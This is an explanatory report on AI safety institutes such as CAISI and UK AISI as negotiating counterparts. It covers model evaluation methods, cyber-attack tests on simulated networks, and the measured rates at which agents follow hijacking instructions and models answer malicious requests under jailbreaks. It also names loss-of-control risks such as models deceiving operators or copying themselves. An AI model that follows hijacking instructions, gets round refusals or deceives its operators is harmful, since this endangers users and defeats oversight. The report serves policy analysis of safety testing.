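# AI safety institutes as counterparts in talks between governments: the US centre (CAISI) and its equivalents abroad

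## What is an AI safety institute, and why would two governments bring one into their talks?

An AI safety institute is a government or government-backed body that tests advanced AI models, develops ways to measure their risks and advises the state. The first two were the British AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) and the American body that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both announced in autumn 2023. Japan, Canada, Singapore, South Korea and others followed within about a year, some by creating a new organisation and some by giving the job to an existing one.

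AI safety institutes differ a good deal. The EU AI Office represents the European Union whenever the institutes meet, but it has regulatory powers and does almost no research, according to Elmgren and Guest's November 2024 survey, *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* The other institutes lack regulatory authority, as Digital Watch noted in *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, so they cannot order a company to change a model or hold it back.

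AI safety institutes are an awkward fit for talks between governments. Two governments that want an agreement on dangerous AI models need people who understand the models, and an institute employs such people. The governments also need people who can carry out the agreement once it is signed, and those people usually work elsewhere.

### Models, tests and standards

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 used much the same idea in their joint text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Their definition covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, as well as narrower systems with capabilities that could cause harm.

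The frontier models of 2023 are far behind today's, so an agreement on "frontier models" covers different systems each year unless the parties tie the term to a measured capability. The United States has begun to do this domestically. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in July 2026, explains that under an executive order from June, security agencies working with CAISI are to use a test of cyber capabilities to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". The test is secret because outsiders might learn something about American cyber operations from a public threshold. A foreign government negotiating over "covered frontier models" would therefore not know the threshold that defines them.

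An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. (Safeguards are the measures a developer builds in to stop misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests.) When the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out the new body's plans, it gave four areas for early evaluations:

- help that a model could give to criminals or attackers, for example in hacking, biology or chemistry;
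- effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions;
- the strength of safeguards when somebody deliberately attacks them;
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators, copying itself or adapting to attempts to intervene.

Pre-deployment testing evaluates a model before its developer releases it. The timing matters most for models that anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards. When the UK government launched UK AISI, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the institute's first task as setting up the means to test powerful new models, including open-source ones, before release.

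In its institute's founding paper, the UK government gave two main reasons for a state to test models that companies already test themselves. First, most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, and no outsider could verify the results. Second, some tests require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. For example, a company can check whether its model answers questions about pathogens, but it may not know which answers would help somebody build a weapon.

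According to the same paper, evaluations might miss the limits of a model's capabilities, and UK AISI would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. The government hoped for an early warning system. This matters to negotiators because a finding that a model can do something dangerous is fairly solid evidence, while a failure to find the capability may mean only that the testers did not look hard enough.

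A standard is an agreed written method or requirement. Two laboratories that follow the same standard when they test a model can compare their results. Without a shared standard, two governments may report opposite findings about the same model just because one of them gave it more time or better tools.

These terms give an institute its three usual jobs: testing, standards and guidance, and international cooperation. Lists vary a little. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted research as the first job and placed evaluations at the centre of all three. In its account, research produces the tests, the tests feed into standard procedures, and officials from different countries gain a shared language for risk. Britain's 2023 list had evaluations, basic safety research and information exchange, with no separate heading for standards. Japan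 planned to leave research and development to others and use their methods.

### How the first institutes arose

The British institute began as a temporary team. Araujo and colleagues recount that in April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to concentrate its work on the most advanced models. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. On 26 October, the prime minister announced a permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute, according to the technology secretary's letter to Parliament, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023).

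A week later the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. Its signatories warned of potential "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. Their common agenda included tools for safety testing and "relevant public sector capability". UKAuthority's *UK government launches AI Safety Institute* reported that participants went somewhat further in a separate understanding, sharing an ambition to invest in public testing capacity and to pass on evaluation results to other countries where relevant.

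The institutes were involved in diplomacy from their first week. On 2 November, the day it launched UK AISI, the UK government also announced partnerships with the new American institute and the government of Singapore. Japan set up its own institute in February 2024.

Araujo and colleagues did not address why other countries copied the idea, and the answer is uncertain. One plausible reason is that governments had just promised to build testing capacity, and the British had shown them a way to organise it. An institute was also politically easy to create because it did not require a fight over new regulatory powers. The summits then gave governments deadlines for having something to announce. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, South Korea and Singapore presented their institutes, and a group of governments declared that they wanted to link such bodies in an international network.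 Technical experts from nine countries and the European Union were due to attend the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Having an institute cannot fully explain who was invited to San Francisco. Elmgren and Guest pointed out that Kenya and Australia were invited without having established one. China was not invited. It had joined the Declaration at Bletchley but had not signed the statement in Seoul, and its equivalent, a network of existing institutions called CnAISDA, did not appear until February 2025.

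### Counterparts, and the three kinds of talks

In a negotiation, a counterpart is the official or body that handles a given subject for the other side. A finance minister's counterpart, for example, is the other government's finance minister. In most established fields, both sides know whom to contact.

AI has no such settled pairing. Elmgren and Guest described the problems foreigners face when a country has no single official institute. They must work out for themselves which organisations are influential, and may spend their time on the wrong ones. They also lack a counterpart with an official mandate to gather domestic views and a regular procedure for involving the country's leadership. Elmgren and Guest thought cooperation could still go ahead, at least on narrow topics. Their longer report, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, therefore matched Chinese organisations to particular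 jobs: a think tank inside the industry ministry for evaluations, a national committee for standards, and a university institute for international cooperation.

Pairing counterparts by the job they do works for exchanging methods, where no conversation has to depend on the others, but it is less suited to a binding promise, because somebody still has to bring the separate conversations together and commit the state.

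A meeting's track determines whether it can commit anyone. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments. Track 1.5 talks include private experts and officials acting in an unofficial capacity. Track 2 talks include only private experts.

The unofficial tracks are useful. Experts at the US Institute of Peace explained in a primer that officials in Track 1.5 talks can go beyond their government's talking points and try out an idea before it becomes policy, and that the channel may survive when official talks break down. In Track 2, the same people can meet for years and build trust. A private channel sometimes becomes an official one. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, for example, began as Track 2 talks and ended as Track 1. The United States and China have also used Track 1.5. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, from NTI, a non-profit that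 works on nuclear and biological risks, describes a dialogue on nuclear weapons from 2004 to 2019 in which think-tank experts and retired officials met with serving members of both governments and their militaries.

But neither Track 1.5 nor Track 2 carries the weight of an official meeting, and USIP's experts thought both worked best with some connection to formal policy. Institute staff who are government employees can join Track 1 or Track 1.5, but if they attend a Track 2 meeting in their official role, it is no longer Track 2. A university scientist can speak freely in Track 2 but can't make commitments on anyone's behalf. When one country's testers are civil servants and the other's are professors, the two sides have to negotiate which track to use.

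### Who can promise what: the case of the power grid

Suppose two governments want to agree that any model that can attack a power grid must go through a government review before release. The rule looks simple, and both leaders like it.

To judge whether a model meets that description, someone has to turn "can attack" into a test. They have to decide whether the model must do everything alone or whether helping a skilled intruder is enough, whether to switch the safeguards off, and whether success against a simulated grid in two runs out of a hundred counts. An institute's staff can propose answers, run the test and explain to the other side's testers what the result means. This is technical evaluation, the first of five functions that Asia Society identified as necessary in its July 2026 analysis of coming US-China talks on AI safety.

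The testers need help from security agencies. Judging whether a simulated grid resembles the real one requires knowing the real grid's weaknesses, and the agencies guard that knowledge. They also know what hostile states and criminals can already do without the model. The agencies provide the second function, national-security review.

A review also delays a release, perhaps while a foreign competitor goes ahead, and some officials have to weigh that loss against the danger. Asia Society counts this as a separate function, industrial policy. The fourth function is diplomatic coordination. Someone must settle the wording with the other government, choose the channel and keep agencies at home from contradicting each other in front of foreign officials.

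Finally, a promise to act needs political authorisation from a leader or from someone who clearly speaks for the leader. Even then, if the law gives the state no power to delay a release, the leader can promise only to ask the company to delay it. The other government would be wise to find out whether it is being promised a delay or only a request.

Few governments keep all five functions in one place. Asia Society found that no US agency combines them. CAISI comes closest on technical evaluation, but it does not control releases, and its arrangements with the leading developers are voluntary. China divides the same functions among ministries, party bodies and research institutions. Asia Society calls the resulting problem the expertise-authority gap, meaning that the people who can evaluate models are not the ones who can make decisions about them.

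In the invented case, the agreement could fail even if both governments act in good faith, because it requires both a reliable test and the power to block a release, and each government has only one of these. In the first country, the institute finds that a new model disables the simulated grid in a third of its runs. It reports this to the ministry, which has no legal power to intervene, and the developer releases the model on schedule. In the second country, a security ministry can block any release, but without a reliable test it does not know which ones to block.

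There is a serious argument against giving the institutes the powers they lack. Araujo and colleagues thought that the first institutes had gained from being small, specialised and free of regulatory duties, because they could move quickly, attract leading researchers and stay out of some political fights. An institute that could block a product worth billions would face lawsuits and lobbying, and developers might show it less than they do now. But Araujo and colleagues also suspected that companies had opened their models to government testers partly because refusal might bring tougher rules, so a little authority in the background seems to help the testers. It is unknown how much authority the institutes could hold themselves before developers became less cooperative, since those that rely on voluntary access have mostly not tried.

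The alternative is to keep the functions separate but connect them, so that the testers' findings reach someone with both the power and the duty to respond. Asia Society says a lasting dialogue needs "counterpart capacity", meaning bodies on both sides that do comparable work and have enough technical depth and authority to carry the discussion forward.

Asia Society accepts that mistrust and strategic competition between rivals remain fundamental, but argues that bureaucratic capacity may be the more immediate constraint on talks. Its main precedent is the US-China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. It says that channel lapsed primarily because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it without the backing of institutions that had technical capacity and authority. That may be right, but the channel also ended with a change of US administration, and a single case cannot separate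 the two causes. The power-grid example supports the narrower claim that even two governments that trusted each other completely would need someone to say which models their agreement covered.

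## What does an institute learn by testing a model, and how much of it can another government be told?

A government needs a measurement to say which models an agreement covers. Its testers make several choices in producing one, from what access to request to how to word the report, and two competent institutes can choose differently. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes these choices in some detail for a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, so much of what follows uses it as the example.

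### From access to report

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights (the numbers that training produces) and run it. CAISI ran it on its own cloud servers without needing Z.ai's permission, and its private test questions never reached Z.ai's computers. CAISI tested the American models in the comparison through online services, using versions with some safeguards turned off. The public cannot get these versions, and access to them requires the developer's cooperation.

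Limited access to a model restricts what an institute can test. In July 2026, the British and American institutes examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the institutes could run only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

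The testers also have to choose which risk to test for. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official page for CAISI under its newest name, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks the centre concentrates on. UK AISI has studied similar risks in research on more than 30 frontier systems. A result in one area is little evidence about the others, and even within an area a test may be narrow. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were right.

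One simple cyber task is a "capture the flag" puzzle, in which the model has to find a weakness in a practice system and retrieve hidden text. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks are public, which lets outsiders repeat the test. Others stay private so that developers cannot train on them. One private benchmark is PortBench, in which CAISI asks models to rewrite software tools in another programming language.

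Testers then try to draw out everything the model can do, since a determined attacker would do the same. Much of this depends on how many tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, the model is allowed to use, because with more tokens it can try more approaches. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) explains that testers cap the institute's shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and that the capped results understate what the models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks under the cap, and also solved the sixth on every attempt when the cap was removed. The layout of the prompt can also matter. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

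A developer may train a model to refuse some requests and also add separate filters around it. CAISI turned these filters off in American models when it measured capability, and on, as ordinary users would find them, when it measured safeguards. It left the trained refusals in place throughout, although people who download an open-weight model can remove them, so its results show only how easy misuse is through prompting. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests but never refused during ten longer tasks that involved developing working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw).

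Scoring is easy in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model either retrieves the flag or does not. Written answers need a grader, and CAISI uses other AI models to grade some of them. A score also needs something to compare it with. UK AISI gave its chemistry and biology questions to people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Without those figures, a reader might mistake a model's score of 50% for a poor result.

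A useful report includes the test conditions as well as the score. CAISI published its token budgets, settings and margins of error for GLM-5.2, and put Z.ai's claims beside its findings. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Small differences remain even between careful reports. On ExploitBench, a public test of exploit development, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% with a standard error of 0.9 points. In their joint report on Kimi K3 later that month, UK AISI and CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24%.

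### Ten attempts on a simulated network

The best-known British test is a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines, and a full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network.

In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, finished the attack in three of ten attempts, using up to 100 million tokens in each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The institute then received a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, and in May it reported that this version had finished the attack in six of ten attempts.

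It is tempting to conclude that the model had become twice as good. Ten attempts are too few for that. Suppose that every attempt is independent and has the same unknown chance of success. If a fraction *p* of *n* attempts succeeds, the 95% Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for that chance:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96.

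Three successes in ten give a range of about 11% to 60% for the true rate, and six in ten give a range of about 31% to 83%. Any true rate between about 31% and 60% fits both results.

If the two versions were equally capable and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, chance would split the successes at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time. However, overlapping intervals do not prove that the versions are equally capable.

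Suppose two institutes each give the same model ten attempts at a task, and its true success rate is 45%. Each institute has about a 27% chance of seeing three or fewer successes and about a 26% chance of seeing six or more. One could therefore honestly report that the model usually fails while the other reports that it usually succeeds. If their governments had agreed to review any model that succeeds in at least half its attempts, only one of them would then review this model.

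With more attempts, say 30 successes in 100 and 60 in 100, the intervals would shrink to about 22–40% and 50–69% and no longer overlap. This would take ten times as much computing and would reduce only the effect of luck, while differences in token budgets or tools would remain.

UK AISI had other evidence of improvement. The April version failed to complete a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which the newer one finished in three of ten attempts. The newer version was therefore probably better, though the ten-attempt comparison alone is weak evidence of that.

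The average number of steps completed adds some detail but is easy to misread. As TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes, later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has done less than half the work.

The networks are also easier to attack than many real ones, because they have no active defenders and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A foreign government told only "six of ten" would not know any of this.

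### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI has a standing instruction to evaluate Chinese models, under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Its main published evaluations so far are these:

| Chinese models (date published) | American models in the comparison | Tests | Main finding on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 19 benchmarks | Behind on almost every benchmark, most of all in software and cyber |
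| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 8 capability benchmarks and a censorship test | Best Chinese model at its release, a modest advance on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | 9 benchmarks | About 8 months behind the American frontier |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Mainly Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 9 capability benchmarks, plus security and safeguards | Level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 |
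| Kimi K3 (July 2026, with UK AISI) | The most cyber-capable American models | ExploitBench and "The Last Ones" | Well behind those models, ahead of GLM-5.2 |

The September 2025 evaluation was the most harshly presented. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called it a comparison of American and "adversary AI" and said that American AI "dominates". Some of the findings were serious. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals), the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

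Other findings are easier to dispute. CAISI said DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but it based this on a single American model that did similar work for 35% less. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5 mini. CAISI also counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found four times as many in DeepSeek's answers. That may matter to a business choosing a chatbot, but it has little to do with whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Three months later, CAISI ran an expanded version of the narrative test on Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

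Asia Society sees a difficulty for diplomacy in CAISI's expertise, which makes it indispensable to any serious discussion of model evaluation but also ties it to assessments of Chinese companies that are sometimes politicised. A Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether CAISI's staff were there to compare methods or to collect material for a press release.

The findings since then give some reason to trust the testers more than the early publicity would suggest, because some of them do not favour American companies. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks, which reversed the earlier conclusion. In July, CAISI reported that none of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks it tried had worked on GLM-5.2, although the model was less resistant than the American ones to tailored attacks.

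The claim that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind needs more careful interpretation. CAISI used item response theory, a method from school testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task a difficulty *δ*, and the model succeeds with probability *σ*(*θ* − *δ*), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales the abilities so that a model 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

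DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time. DeepSeek V4 matched the level of GPT-5, an American model that was roughly eight months old at the time.

A single ability score hides large differences between subjects. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of mathematics problems, but DeepSeek V4 scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, and 32% to 71% on a difficult set of capture-the-flag tasks. CAISI estimated the 32% from a subset of those tasks. It gave its five subject areas equal weight. More weight on mathematics would have shortened the lag, and more on hacking would probably have lengthened it.

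By DeepSeek's own figures, the model performed about as well as American ones released only about two months earlier. CAISI said that it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and had not picked them by their results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, which makes a faulty set-up less likely. The benchmarks may still happen to suit American models. UK AISI, which looked only at cyber capabilities, estimated that one open-weight model was four to seven months behind the frontier. The two estimates measure different things, so they need not conflict, but a negotiator would be wrong to quote either as "the gap between China and America".

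CAISI's safeguard comparisons have a different weakness. It tested the American models with their developers' filters and GLM-5.2 without any, reasoning that somebody who downloads GLM-5.2 gets no filters. That is a fair way to judge the downloaded model, but a less fair way to judge Z.ai, whose own online service CAISI did not test. CAISI acknowledged that tests through that service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

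The British and American testers called their findings on Kimi K3 preliminary. The model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished one of its ten attempts, for which the Wilson interval is about 2–40%, so this count alone cannot separate it from the April version of Mythos Preview. The gap with the best American models was clearer on ExploitBench, where they achieved the most severe kind of exploit in 20 of 41 tasks on average and Kimi K3 never did. Still, Kimi K3's one completed run of "The Last Ones" meant that a model due for public download had finished an attack that no model had completed before April.

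### DualChem, a chemistry test with hidden questions

CAISI writes some of its tests with outside partners. Under a research agreement announced in February 2025, it worked with Scale AI, an American company that builds tests for AI models, on a benchmark called DualChem. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the government chose chemistry as the subject.

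DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and planning how to make them. Experts selected the questions, and people with doctorates reviewed them. The questions are realistic, and their answers could help either a legitimate chemist or somebody with bad intentions. This is closer to the problem a developer faces than the plainly harmful requests that earlier tests mostly used.

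Scale AI ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models generally answered about 50% correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Their assessments of a question's danger often differed from the experts', and they usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dual-use. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

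A government can learn more from these results about how models handle doubtful requests than about how much they help a would-be attacker. Scale AI wants to know how much "uplift" a novice gets, meaning help beyond what they already know. A set of questions can give only indirect evidence of this, because measuring it directly would mean comparing novices with and without the model. UK AISI said of its own chemistry and biology questions that knowledge alone falls well short of the support a trained researcher gives in a laboratory. The figures also come from Scale AI, which has an interest in governments buying more tests like this one.

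The company does not circulate the questions. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, so a government needs questions that are new to the models. This complicates international cooperation, because the partner who most wants to check the result will want to see the questions.

### What can be shared, from easiest to hardest

An institute cooperating with a foreign government can offer anything from advice on running a test to the model itself. The options below are ordered by a judgement of how much the sharer could lose, and the order could change in particular cases.

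General methods are the easiest to share, and the British and American institutes already publish many of theirs. UK AISI offers a software toolkit called Inspect, which CAISI used to test DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. In June 2026, UK AISI announced that it was also releasing parts of the research software behind its evaluations. CAISI has published its improvements to AgentDojo, a framework for testing whether attackers can hijack an AI agent. A Chinese laboratory can use all of this without permission. An institute that shares its methods loses a little of its technical lead, and developers learn roughly how its tests work. It can still withhold the most sensitive part, the specific attacks, since CAISI advises testers to develop new ones for each system anyway.

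Sharing safety practices, the methods developers and governments use to guard a model, is somewhat riskier. These include filtering dangerous requests and protecting the model's weights from theft. Asia Society gives an American example of sharing a defence while keeping assessments secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. The agency and Anthropic also developed a filter for nuclear topics, and other developers are receiving the method through an industry group. But someone who knows exactly how a filter works has a better chance of getting past it, so a government might explain the principle to a rival and keep the details secret.

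An institute can send aggregate results, such as "six of ten attempts", in one line. Institutes often publish these results after a model's release. Before release they are more sensitive, because they describe a company's unfinished product, and a developer that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it. A rival can also learn from a result what has become possible and which company to watch. Governments may have political reasons to withhold results too. Asia Society notes reports that officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause publication of its evaluations while the government implemented that month's executive order. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments nevertheless appeared in July.

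Test questions are harder to share because sharing can ruin them. If a question ends up in a model's training data, a correct answer may show only that the model remembers it, and the institute has to write a replacement. Some questions are also dangerous. Expert questions about weapons chemistry give the reader an idea of which steps worry the experts, and a record of a successful jailbreak or exploit is a working attack. An institute cannot take this material back once it has shared it. Two institutes could instead agree on a description of the test, write their own questions to fit it and compare only the scores, but they would have to trust that the two sets were equally difficult.

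A danger threshold is the level of capability at which a government decides to act. Disclosing it can reveal which attacks the government believes it could not stop, and developers could adjust a model to score just below it. A threshold on a public benchmark would reveal much less than the classified American one for cyber capabilities. Two governments could probably agree on it, but it would be a cruder guide to the danger.

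Access to the model is the hardest thing to share. Anyone given the weights can keep the model permanently. Access through an online service is safer for the owner, but a foreign tester who can use a model with its filters off can also use it to prepare attacks or train another model on its answers. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers consider access necessary for a meaningful safety assessment, and that people in Washington can easily take this argument as pressure to hand over sensitive technology.

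The US and China are not equally able to check each other's models. CAISI could examine DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 without Chinese help because the weights were public, but a Chinese institute has no similar way to examine GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview with the filters off. American officials can therefore check much of what they hear about Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese officials would have to take many American results on trust. The American advantage would shrink if Chinese companies stopped releasing the weights of their best models.

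## How is the US centre organised, funded and led?

CAISI is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the US Commerce Department. NIST is the country's measurement agency, which keeps official time, calibrates instruments, supplies laboratories with reference materials and writes technical guidelines, most of which are voluntary for companies. On paper, the head of CAISI reports to NIST's director, who reports to the commerce secretary, who reports to the president.

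NIST is a sensible home for people who test models because it is a measurement agency. It is also not a regulator, so companies can show it unfinished products more freely. The drawback is that the centre is removed from the people who make decisions. During 2026 the White House brought it closer to them, though mostly in ways its supporters had not hoped for.

### Three names since 2023

The Biden administration founded the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under the president's executive order on AI. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its job was to assess risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring companies and others together in a consortium on responsible development. President Trump revoked Biden's order within a week of returning to office in January 2025 but did not close the institute.

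The institute's position was uncertain for some months, and it took no part in the international AI summit in Paris in early 2025. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a new name was days away. An early draft of the press release kept most of the institute's responsibilities, including international work. On 3 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that omitted "safety". He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

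Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Investing News Network saw a sharp break with the Biden years. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation described the core mission as continuing under a new name, with support from both parties.

After it was renamed, the centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also gained new tasks, such as looking for backdoors (hidden means of access) and foreign influence in "adversary" systems. NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. At an awards ceremony a week before the change was announced, Lutnick said companies wanted somewhere to have a model checked. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI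 Standards and Innovation* quotes him as adding, "we're not going to regulate it".

One of CAISI's tasks is to represent American interests abroad, both to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to help ensure American dominance of international standards. This gives CAISI officials a clear mandate to attend international meetings. The mandate is compatible with comparing test methods, but it is much harder to reconcile with a shared rule on when companies may release a model, because that is the kind of rule CAISI is supposed to resist.

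The centre's third name followed a government-wide change of vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which NASA cites in its updated explainer, Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024). The order directs federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" on websites, in reports and in other documents that are not laws, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

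The exact date the centre was renamed is unclear, but it was almost certainly in the two weeks after the order. NIST last changed its general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, and a Reuters report on CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, used the name CAISSI on 12 October.

The order gives the new term "superintelligence" the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so the centre's subject has not narrowed to what researchers usually mean by the word, a machine that surpasses people in every field. NIST now lists much the same tasks for the centre as it did in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

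### Legal basis, money and staff

No law defines CAISI's responsibilities, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. They include testing American and foreign models and, in theory, coordinating other agencies on AI risks. The centre began under one president's order and outlasted that order because the next administration found a use for it. Lutnick was able to change its name and mission with an announcement, and a later commerce secretary could do the same.

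CAISI has little money. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, puts its allocation at $10 million a year. Transformer's figure for 2026 is about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is spreading over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. Britain's institute has eight times CAISI's budget according to the Associated Press and almost six times according to Transformer, and the loan probably explains most of that difference too.

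For that sum, as Asia Society points out, the government expects independent tests of systems that cost billions of dollars to train.

NIST's page on the centre doesn't give the number of staff, but the Associated Press calls the centre "tiny", and Transformer says that UK AISI has more than three times as many people. Despite its size, Transformer reports, CAISI is widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington. They include its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. But a centre this small loses a lot when a few people leave, and the Associated Press reports that some have left.

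Two proposals in Congress would change CAISI's position. The more modest is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in the last week of June 2026. It would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some members wanted more, according to Transformer, but $20 million was the most a bill could give the agency under a House rule that enforces ceilings set by the Appropriations Committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected that with this money CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

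The other proposal is the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor, although they could ignore the auditor's recommendations. By July the draft had little chance of passing in that Congress, mainly because most Democrats thought it would override too many state laws. Its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

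Establishing CAISI in law would make it harder for a hostile administration to close the centre, and Transformer argues that the stability might attract better job candidates. But a law that only listed the centre's present tasks would not stop the White House from removing its head or delaying a report. Congress would have to add rules on appointment and publication to prevent that.

Some lawmakers have also questioned whether CAISI belongs in the Commerce Department, since officials charged with promoting economic growth may not welcome a finding that a profitable product is dangerous. The AI Security and Innovation Act calls for a study of moving CAISI elsewhere within the department. In private discussions, members have considered moving it to one of three other departments. Energy has national-security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, State has expertise in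 diplomacy, and War (the renamed Defense Department) has expertise in the military uses of AI.

The choice of department would affect who could meet CAISI's staff. Moving CAISI to the State Department would put its testers in the same department as the diplomats who negotiate. Moving it to the Department of War would probably make contact with China harder, because a Chinese university scientist can meet somebody from a measurement agency much more easily than somebody from the American military.

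### What developers give, and what they get

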